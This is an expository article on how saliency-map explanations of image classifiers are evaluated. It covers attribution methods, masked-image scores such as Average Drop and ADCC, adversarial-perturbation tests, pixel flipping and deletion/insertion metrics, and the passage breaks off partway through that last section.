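# Testing Explanations of Image Classifiers with Masked Images and Adversarial Attacks

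## Saliency maps and the difficulty of checking them

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "husky". The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Most current work uses neural networks, whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. A final step called softmax can turn the scores into probabilities by dividing $\exp S_c(x)$, where $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The probability of a class can therefore rise even when its score does not, if the scores of other classes fall.

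This output doesn't show which parts of the picture produced it. A saliency map is an array of scores, one per pixel, meant to show how important each pixel is to the classifier's output. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the picture. A procedure that produces saliency maps is called an attribution method. A doctor could use a saliency map to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, and a developer could use one to discover that a network has learned the wrong thing. Both uses depend on the map being right, which is hard to check.

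### Attribution methods in outline

The simplest method is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. For a colour pixel, which has three values, they kept the derivative with the largest magnitude. Close to the given image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs, with these derivatives as the weights, so a pixel with a large derivative is treated as important.

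A gradient can vanish exactly where an input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only thing that raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$, typically a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

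$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's output for the class being explained. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the input's score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. With a black baseline, however, the formula gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

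Gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the noise arises because the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that people can't tell apart. They add random noise to the image, compute a map, repeat this about 50 times and average the maps. A later variant, SmoothGrad-Squared, squares the values in each map before averaging, so that positive and negative values no longer cancel and large values count for more.

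Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on an inner layer of the network, the last convolutional layer. This layer computes a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and shows where in the picture that pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A^k$ by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score over that map. It then sums the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. For VGG, one of the networks used in the paper, the result has only 14 by 14 cells. It shows large soft patches when stretched to the size of the picture, whereas a gradient map shows scattered points.

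Other methods hide parts of the image and observe the output, so they need no access to the network's interior. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of the image to find which ones the classification depended on. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys out many random combinations of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs and takes each patch's weight as its importance.

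Different methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

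In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations for language models. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Similarly, a saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier relied on, whether or not it looks sensible. Most people would prefer the more sensible-looking of two conflicting maps, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this preference confuses plausibility with faithfulness.

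Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. A faithful map for this classifier highlights the snow. A map that highlighted the animal's ears and muzzle would look far more reasonable, but it would be wrong. After 27 graduate students saw LIME's explanations, the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

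The example also undermines a common way of scoring maps, comparing them with boxes people have drawn around the objects. Selvaraju and colleagues ran such a test on VGG-16 and reported a localisation error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for a plain gradient map. These figures measure how well the maps locate objects, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness because a perfectly faithful map of the wolf classifier would do badly on the same test.

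Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement should play no part in faithfulness tests, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They extended the objection to studies that measure whether explanations help users. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

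### Why there is no correct answer to compare with

In the wolf experiment, the researchers knew the cue because they had planted it, and others have since planted artificial triggers in images so that they would also know the correct answer. For ordinary classifiers, the correct answer is not known. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the general problem that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

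Complete knowledge of the function would not always help either. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise in output, from 0 to 1, to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the path from baseline to input. Another respectable method averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, and it gives each input half the credit. The two answers differ even though the function is fully known, because "importance" has more than one reasonable meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective".

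In early work, Smilkov and colleagues stated that there was no ground truth for saliency maps and judged the maps by eye on a random sample of 200 images. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would make the map look better but less faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness separately. Their reference was the change in the network's score when they masked patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with this reference was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both correlations are low, and the reference itself comes from an attribution method.

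Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method and artefacts of altering the data. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any good method should have, and argued that Integrated Gradients was the natural choice among the methods that satisfied theirs. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount this in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) and offer four repaired sets of axioms. Even a correct proof of this kind only picks out a method given the axioms. It provides no measurement for a reader who doubts the axioms or the choice of a black baseline, which is why tasks that yield a measurable score are appealing.

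### Two kinds of task

In one kind of task, the saliency map determines which pixels stay visible and which are removed or dimmed, and the classifier then processes this explanation-masked image. If the map selected the right pixels, the classifier's answer should stay the same when only those pixels remain and change when they are removed. Early scores simply compared the classifier's confidence before and after masking.

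The other kind of task uses an algorithm to find a small change to the image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The algorithm is allowed to change only the pixels that the map ranks highest, or only the rest. If the classifier relied on the highest-ranked pixels, slight changes to them should be enough to fool it, and an attack on the remaining pixels should require larger changes.

Tasks that hide pixels require several choices, including whether to start with the pixels the map ranks most relevant or least relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg describe both orders as stress tests of the map, because erasing the most relevant parts should change the decision and erasing the least relevant should not. They also point out, without endorsing it, the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Suppose a dog's ears and its muzzle are each sufficient for the answer "dog".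 Removing either one alone does not change the answer, so a test that removes one part at a time would rate both as irrelevant.

A classifier needs a number at every pixel position, so each removed pixel must be given a replacement value, which may be black, the average colour, a blur or an estimate from neighbouring pixels. The choice matters because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on photographs with many blacked-out pixels. A difference between training and test images is called distribution shift, and it can change the output by itself. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to an early test by Samek and colleagues, which randomly varied the highest-ranked pixels and measured the drop in score. They noted that the score might drop merely because the altered image was unlike anything in the network's training data.

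Removing pixels step by step produces a curve of the classifier's output, which researchers often summarise by the area under it. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 0.9 on the intact image and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed, starting with the most relevant. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.23. If removing the pixels in random order gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the area is about 0.41. A smaller area is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and the reverse is true when the least relevant are removed first.

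The random order in this example is a control ranking, which orders pixels without using the classifier. An edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using any network, is a more demanding control because objects have outlines, and removing them may well worsen a classifier's performance. If an attribution method does no better than the edge detector, the comparison gives no evidence that the method's maps contain information about the network.

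### Adversarial perturbations

Tasks of the second kind use tools from research on the security of classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple linear model to explain why such changes exist. If each of $n$ input values shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

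The same reasoning gave them the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which takes a single step:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ is the loss, which is large when the network with weights $\theta$ does badly at predicting the correct label $y$. The attack computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 caused a simple classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the test images.

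FGSM is quick and crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its inventors designed it for speed, and that it does not look for the smallest change that works. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the rule as

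$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ pulls any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original image back to that limit. Runs often start from a random point within the limit. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), argued from experiments that PGD is close to the best attack available to anyone who uses only gradients, and it became the standard test. The strength of the attack matters when researchers use it to score maps. An attack that succeeds proves that a perturbation of a given size exists, whereas one that fails may simply have missed it, so a weak attack makes the pixels it targets look less important than they are.

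It is easy to confine either attack to part of the image by setting the change to zero everywhere else. This avoids black holes and grey patches, but distribution shift is still a concern. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial images as unlikely to occur naturally. The attacks also resemble some of the maps. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted a large derivative as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most, which is nearly what an attacker wants to know. Importance in this sense means sensitivity to small changes, and a pixel can be sensitive even if removing it would not change the classifier's answer.

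### Two meanings of robustness

In papers on saliency maps, "robustness" often means that the map stays the same when the image changes slightly. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measured this by rotating, shifting, brightening, compressing or adding noise to images, and comparing maps only where the predicted class had not changed. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average similarity score was 0.72 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for LIME, where 1 would mean identical maps. They suggested that Grad-CAM's maps are more stable because their low-resolution grid absorbs small disturbances. They also warned that a perfectly stable method can consistently highlight irrelevant pixels.

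The other kind of robustness is the classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer under attack. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) devised a training method that made a network's saliency maps easier to manipulate without changing its resistance to ordinary attacks, so a score for one kind of robustness cannot be used to measure the other.

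The tasks examined here use the second sense, limited to a set of pixels chosen by the saliency map. The attack may change only those pixels, and the score depends on how well the classifier resists it. The classifier stays fixed, so its resistance to attacks on the whole image is the same for every map. When two maps are tested with the same attack and the same number of pixels, any difference in their scores therefore comes from which pixels they selected.

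## Classifying the image that the explanation leaves visible

The simplest masked-image benchmark measures how much of the classifier's confidence remains after masking. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Grad-CAM++* to show that their attribution method improved on Grad-CAM.

Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, a visual pattern that occupies only a few cells gets a small weight and shows only faintly in the result. In the paper's made-up example, three 80-cell feature maps respond to parts of the object in 15, 4 and 2 cells, so Grad-CAM weights them 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients and weights the positive ones cell by cell, so all three patterns count equally. Its maps therefore tend to cover more of an object, and more of the objects when a picture contains several of the same class, which also affects the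 benchmark.

### Average Drop and Increase in Confidence

To make the explanation-masked image, Chattopadhyay and colleagues stretch the map to the size of the picture and multiply each pixel by its score. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a pixel with a score of 1 is unchanged, one with 0.5 keeps half its value, and one with 0 disappears. Most of the picture is therefore dimmed rather than fully kept or removed.

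Let $u_i$ be the classifier's confidence in its predicted class on the unmasked image $i$, and $m_i$ its confidence in the same class on the masked version. Over $N$ images, the two scores are

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(u_i-m_i,\,0)}{u_i}$$

$$\text{Increase in Confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[m_i>u_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A good map should have a low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence, since hiding a distracting background may make the classifier more certain. The original paper leaves $N$ out of the printed formula for Average Drop but describes the score as an average over the dataset. The formula does divide by the original confidence, and a footnote confirms that a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a 50% drop.

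Suppose masking lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.60 on one image and raises it from 0.50 to 0.70 on another. The first image has a drop of 0.20/0.80, or 25%. The second has a drop of zero, because the maximum in the formula counts gains as zero. Average Drop is therefore 12.5%, and Increase in Confidence is 50% because one of the two images improved. Mean confidence is 0.65 both before and after masking, so Average Drop can be positive even when mean confidence does not fall.

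Later papers give different formulas for the drop. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) leaves out the division, which would give 10 percentage points in the example. The formula printed in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) divides by the confidence on the masked image, which would give 16.7%. This may well be a misprint, since a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 would be a drop of 700%.

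The original comparison also included a win rate, the percentage of images on which the network's confidence fell less with Grad-CAM++'s explanation than with Grad-CAM's. The comparison covered AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using the validation images of ImageNet and the smaller PASCAL VOC 2007.

| Network and dataset | Average Drop: Grad-CAM++ | Average Drop: Grad-CAM | Increase: Grad-CAM++ | Increase: Grad-CAM | Win rate of Grad-CAM++ |
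|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 | 82.86 | 8.24 | 3.16 | 86.56 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84 | 46.56 | 17.05 | 13.42 | 70.72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 | 30.36 | 22.16 | 22.11 | 60.51 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 29.16 | 45.82 | 19.76 | 14.38 | 72.79 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 19.53 | 28.54 | 18.96 | 21.43 | 61.47 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 16.19 | 20.86 | 19.52 | 21.99 | 58.61 |

Grad-CAM++ has the lower Average Drop in every row, but its lead on ImageNet shrinks to about 1.5 points with ResNet-50. Grad-CAM has the better Increase in Confidence on VOC 2007 with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though the paper presents those results as further support for Grad-CAM++.

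### The advantage of showing more

The classifier usually loses less confidence when a map leaves more of the image visible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tried to address it by fixing the visible area. They kept only the pixels above a given percentile of each map, at full strength, and plotted the classifier's remaining confidence for a range of percentiles. Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM throughout.

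Later results make this answer less certain. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) used a stricter version of the test, which kept only the top 15% of pixels. On the VOC 2007 test images, the drop with VGG-16 was 60.63% for Grad-CAM++ and 49.47% for Grad-CAM, and with ResNet-50 it was 41.77% and 35.80%. This reverses the original ranking. The two studies used different images and trained networks, so their results do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that the order of the methods isn't stable once the area is fixed. There is also no agreed area, and *Abs-CAM* (2022) kept the top 50%.

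The elaborate weighting in Grad-CAM++ also seems to contribute little to its scores. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with a simplified method, which is Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. On a related confidence measure, where 1 means equal performance, Grad-CAM++ scored 1.24 and 1.27 relative to Grad-CAM, but only 1.06 and 1.01 relative to the simplified method.

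Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, tested the advantage of large maps with an extreme case. They built Fake-CAM, a method designed to explain nothing. For every picture and every classifier, its map is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0, so the masked image is almost identical to the original. They compared Fake-CAM with real methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

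With VGG-16, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15%. The best real method was Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by how much the classifier's confidence rises when the image is masked with that map alone, and its Average Drop was 26.13%. Fake-CAM's Increase in Confidence was 45.51%, against 24.75% for Score-CAM. This score counts every rise, however small, and blanking one corner slightly raises the confidence on nearly half the images. Fake-CAM had a better Average Drop than the real methods on all six networks tested. Poppi and colleagues state that it also beat them on Increase in Confidence for all six, but in their own figures Score-CAM scored higher with ResNet-101 (47.93% against 43.98%) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70% against 42.43%).

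The same experiments also measured map size as the average score per pixel. With ResNet-50, it was about 22% for Grad-CAM and 44% for Grad-CAM++, so the newer method's maps let through twice as much of the picture. Average Drop was 32.99% for Grad-CAM and 12.82% for Grad-CAM++. The gap was far smaller in the original study, which reported 30.36% and 28.90% for the same methods, type of network and dataset. Implementation details evidently affect the results, so it is unsafe to compare Average Drop figures from different papers.

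A method can also target the score directly. Score-CAM builds its maps from the classifier's confidence on masked images. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) searches, for each image, for the combination of feature maps that maximises the class score of the masked image. It reports that the method largely outperforms others in this family on classification-based scores. This is expected, since the benchmark measures nearly the same quantity that the method optimises.

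A map can score well on this kind of test and still be plainly wrong. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a VGG-style network modified so that it cannot use the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels. Any importance that a map assigns to those rows is therefore wrong. Every method tested except HiResCAM highlighted them to some extent, even Opti-CAM, which the researchers had tuned to reach a low Average Drop. The benchmark cannot detect this fault because leaving irrelevant pixels visible does not lower the classifier's confidence.

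### Penalising size: the ADCC score

Poppi and colleagues proposed to combine Average Drop with two further quantities. Complexity is the size measure already mentioned, the average score per pixel, and lower is better. Coherency measures whether a method repeats itself. One computes a map, masks the image with it, computes a second map from the masked image and correlates the two. The correlation is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the maps match. With all three expressed as fractions, the combined score is their harmonic mean, after reversing the two for which lower is better:

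$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

For Score-CAM on VGG-16, Coherency was 0.938, Complexity 0.203 and Average Drop 0.261. The three terms in the bracket are about 1.07, 1.25 and 1.35, which gives an ADCC of 0.817. A harmonic mean is near zero when any one of its parts is near zero. Fake-CAM has a Complexity of 1, which makes 1 − Complexity zero, so its ADCC is practically zero.

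The penalty also changes the ranking of real methods. With ResNeXt-101, Grad-CAM had by far the worst Average Drop of the real methods, 24.12% against 5.37% for Score-CAM, yet it had the best ADCC, 77.62 against 75.60, because its maps were little more than half the size. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differed widely in Average Drop but nearly tied in ADCC, at 75.27 and 75.86. The formula therefore determines how much loss of confidence a smaller map can offset. Poppi and colleagues weight the three parts of ADCC equally, a choice that doesn't follow from anything about the classifier.

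Each of the added parts has drawn objections. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that a map with few highlighted pixels is not always the best, and that a map that highlights nothing gets the best Complexity score. They add that meaningless maps with high Coherency are easy to construct. Fake-CAM, for example, scored 100%. The assumption that a smaller highlighted area is better can fail in satellite images. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of an image labelled "forest" in which trees fill almost the entire frame. A correct map covers nearly everything, so scores that reward sparse or simple maps penalize it.

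Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that ADCC inherits the weaknesses of its parts. This overstates the problem for extreme maps, since a map that highlights nothing would remove nearly all of the classifier's confidence and so get a low harmonic mean. But a map between the extremes can score well. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM, which dims the image by assigning 0.5 to every pixel except two, one set to 0 and one to 1. Its Complexity is about 0.5, and its Coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If the dimming does not lower the classifier's confidence, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75, which is close to what real methods achieved in the earlier study. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM scored comparably to real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

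The same researchers checked the scores on images for which the correct explanation is known. These images show coloured geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds taken from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so a classifier can identify the class only from the shape. Across ten attribution methods, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the maps' similarity to the true shape. It also came last on a second artificial dataset, which shows birds with removable parts. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop in the combined score with a measure based on removing pixels in order of importance. They acknowledge that their shapes are much simpler than photographs.

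Despite this, the original scores are still used. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Average Drop and Increase in Confidence as widely used and calls evaluation a persistent source of disagreement. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) warns that Fake-CAM can get nearly perfect scores, but relies mainly on ADCC, Increase in Confidence and one other confidence score.

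### An earlier score for small regions

In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, published a few months before Grad-CAM++, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) built the preference for small regions into the score. They defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. The two can differ greatly in size. In a photograph of several seals, part of one face with whiskers was enough for over 90% confidence, but preventing a confident classification required covering far more of the picture.

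They also worried about what a mask adds to a picture. Painting the hidden part green may suggest grass, and so raise the probability of "giraffe". A finely patterned mask can act as an adversarial perturbation: they show one that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly and makes the classifier lose the cat altogether. For their score they therefore avoided masks. They cut out the tightest rectangle that contains the whole highlighted region, stretched it to the classifier's input size and classified that. If the rectangle takes up a fraction $a$ of the image and the classifier gives the class a probability $p$, the score is

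$$s(a,p)=\log\big(\max(a,\,0.05)\big)-\log(p)$$

Lower scores are better. A crop covering a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores about −1.16, while the whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. Fake-CAM would do badly on this metric. The floor of 0.05 on the crop's share of the image stops tiny crops from dominating.

The formula also has a loophole, because it depends only on the ratio of area to probability. A crop that covers 5% of the image and lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 scores −0.69, much better than the intact image, although the classifier no longer recognises the object with any confidence. The rectangular crop also represents the map only crudely. Two small highlighted spots in opposite corners produce a crop of the entire image, including areas the map did not select.

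Dabkowski and Gal tested the score on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with several boxes drawn without reference to the classifier:

| Source of the region | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Boxes drawn by people around the object | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained masking network | 0.318 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.415 |
| Plain gradient | 0.451 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
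| Whole image | 1.366 |

The central box works as a control ranking, and all three attribution methods beat it. None beat the boxes drawn by people, which, like the central box, contain no information about GoogLeNet. The masking network came closest, but it had been trained to find small regions on which the classifier stays confident, which is close to what the score measures. A good score on this test shows that a region is compact and recognisable. A method can therefore score well by marking the object, which would be the wrong explanation for a classifier like the one that recognised wolves by snow.

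### Pasting the selected pixels elsewhere

Whether a region is sufficient may depend on how the hidden pixels around it are filled in. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of an ibex. Filling the hidden pixels with each of four fixed values produced a small set of pixels that a network still classified as "ibex", and none of the four sets overlapped with the animal. If a set keeps its classification only with the filling used to find it, the filling probably contributes to that classification.

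The proposed remedy, ConvAD, switches off the parts of the network that process the hidden region instead of altering the image. It does this by setting the corresponding activations to zero at several points in the network. An algorithm then uses a saliency map to search for a minimal set of pixels on which the network still gives the original class, with at least a chosen fraction of its original confidence.

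To test such a set, Chanchal and colleagues paste it into 100 single-coloured backgrounds and 100 images of other classes from the same dataset. Their score, which they call robustness, is the proportion of these backgrounds on which the network still returns the original class. Robustness in this sense is different from the stability of a map and from a classifier's resistance to attack. They used 150 images from each of three datasets and three networks (ResNet-50, RegNetY-12GF and EfficientNet-V2), and compared ConvAD with four fixed fillings and with LayerMask, an earlier technique that also works inside the network.

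On plain backgrounds, the sets found with ConvAD kept their class more often than the others in most cases, and the paper reports an average advantage in robustness of 30 to 40%. No fixed filling was consistently best. With RegNetY, for example, the lowest and highest pixel values gave similar results on ImageNet, while zero seemed the most suitable filling on PASCAL VOC. All the figures were lower when the backgrounds were images of other classes. Even when the selected pixels had to preserve 90% of the original confidence, ConvAD's sets kept their class on only about 20% of these backgrounds.

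Chanchal and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network classifies the background alone. It gives all classes nearly equal, low probabilities on a plain colour, so a little evidence is enough to determine the top class. It already classifies a photograph of a bus confidently, so the pasted pixels must change that result. Both results are therefore hard to interpret on their own. Success on a plain background is easy to achieve, and failure on the bus photograph does not show that the pasted pixels were poor evidence, because the bus is still there and only one class can rank first.

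Differences in size also complicate this comparison, because a larger patch is more likely to keep its classification on an unfamiliar background. At the 90% threshold, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the researchers' usual search method, ConvAD's sets covered 23.8% of the image on average, compared with 11.0% for sets found with a filling of zero and 13.0% for those found with the average value. With RegNetY, the figures were 15.9%, 6.3% and 6.7%. The paper discounts a good result for a variant of LayerMask on another test because that variant selected much larger regions, and the same caution applies to ConvAD's lead. Size probably does not explain all of that lead, since ConvAD's sets also overlap little with the others and are not just enlarged versions of them. A comparison at equal area would show how much of the lead is due to size.

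### Sufficiency on an unfamiliar picture

All these tests measure whether the visible part of the picture is enough for the classifier, given whatever now surrounds it. Being sufficient in this sense is a weaker property than faithfulness. For the dog whose ears and muzzle are each enough, a map that shows only one of them can pass, although the classifier may have used both on the original photograph.

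A poor result is also ambiguous because the map may have hidden pixels that the classifier needed, or the classifier may simply perform poorly on dimmed, cropped or pasted images. The first benchmark showed a sign of the second problem. On ImageNet, Average Drop was between 63 and 83% for AlexNet, between 37 and 47% for VGG-16 and about 30% for ResNet-50, so the choice of network made more difference than the choice of attribution method. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that more accurate networks had lower drops and suggested that the score might help to find networks that generalise well. If so, the score partly measures the network. Retraining the classifier on masked images would accustom it to them, but the maps would then be tested on a different classifier from the one they explain.

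## Removing and restoring pixels in order of importance

Average Drop tests a saliency map with a single mask, so a map can score well just by leaving more of the picture visible. Stepwise tests avoid this by using only the order in which the map ranks the pixels. They remove the pixels a few at a time, classify the image after each step and record how the output changes. They remove the same number of pixels at each step for every map, so a map can't do better by giving all pixels high scores.

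### Pixel flipping

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) used pixel flipping, an early test of this kind, to check their own attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, according to how much each contributed, so the pixel scores add up roughly to the class score.

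Bach and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black. They flipped pixels by multiplying their values by −1, which turns white into black and black into white. They used the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set and a network with 99.2% accuracy. The network's output for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest scores first, but only slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero.

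Some of the highest-scoring pixels lay outside the digit. Flipping these turned a three into an eight, because the gaps on the left of a three distinguish it from an eight. Scoring the map against the digit's outline would have counted the marked gaps as errors, so Bach and colleagues did not score their maps this way.

Unlike black or white pixels, most pixels in a photograph have no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower but would not effectively hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

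### Perturbing regions of photographs

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the test to photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the saliency map for the predicted class, and replaced every pixel in the top square with a random value. They classified the image after each replacement and continued down the ranking until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

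Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ squares, $f$ the classifier's score for the class, and $L$ the number of steps. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} \left(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right)\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A larger AOPC is better because it means the score fell further and sooner. Random values partly solve the koala problem, because no single colour determines the outcome. Samek and colleagues wanted a region to count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score.

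Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. The deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus came second and the plain gradient last. On SUN397 the gradient did worse than a random order. The network used there had been trained on MIT Places, and they attributed the result to its gradients being less reliable on images outside its training data. The gradient is also at a disadvantage in this test because it measures sensitivity to a small change in a particular direction, whereas the test makes large changes in no particular direction.

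Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP. They argued that the test gives LRP no built-in advantage, because ranking regions by relevance does not depend on LRP's rule that the scores must add up to the output.

### Deletion and insertion

The most widely used versions of the test are two scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced to evaluate their attribution method, RISE. RISE multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability that the classifier returns for the masked image.

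Deletion starts from the real image. It sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, records the probability of the class, and repeats this until no pixels are left. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting probability curve, so a good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

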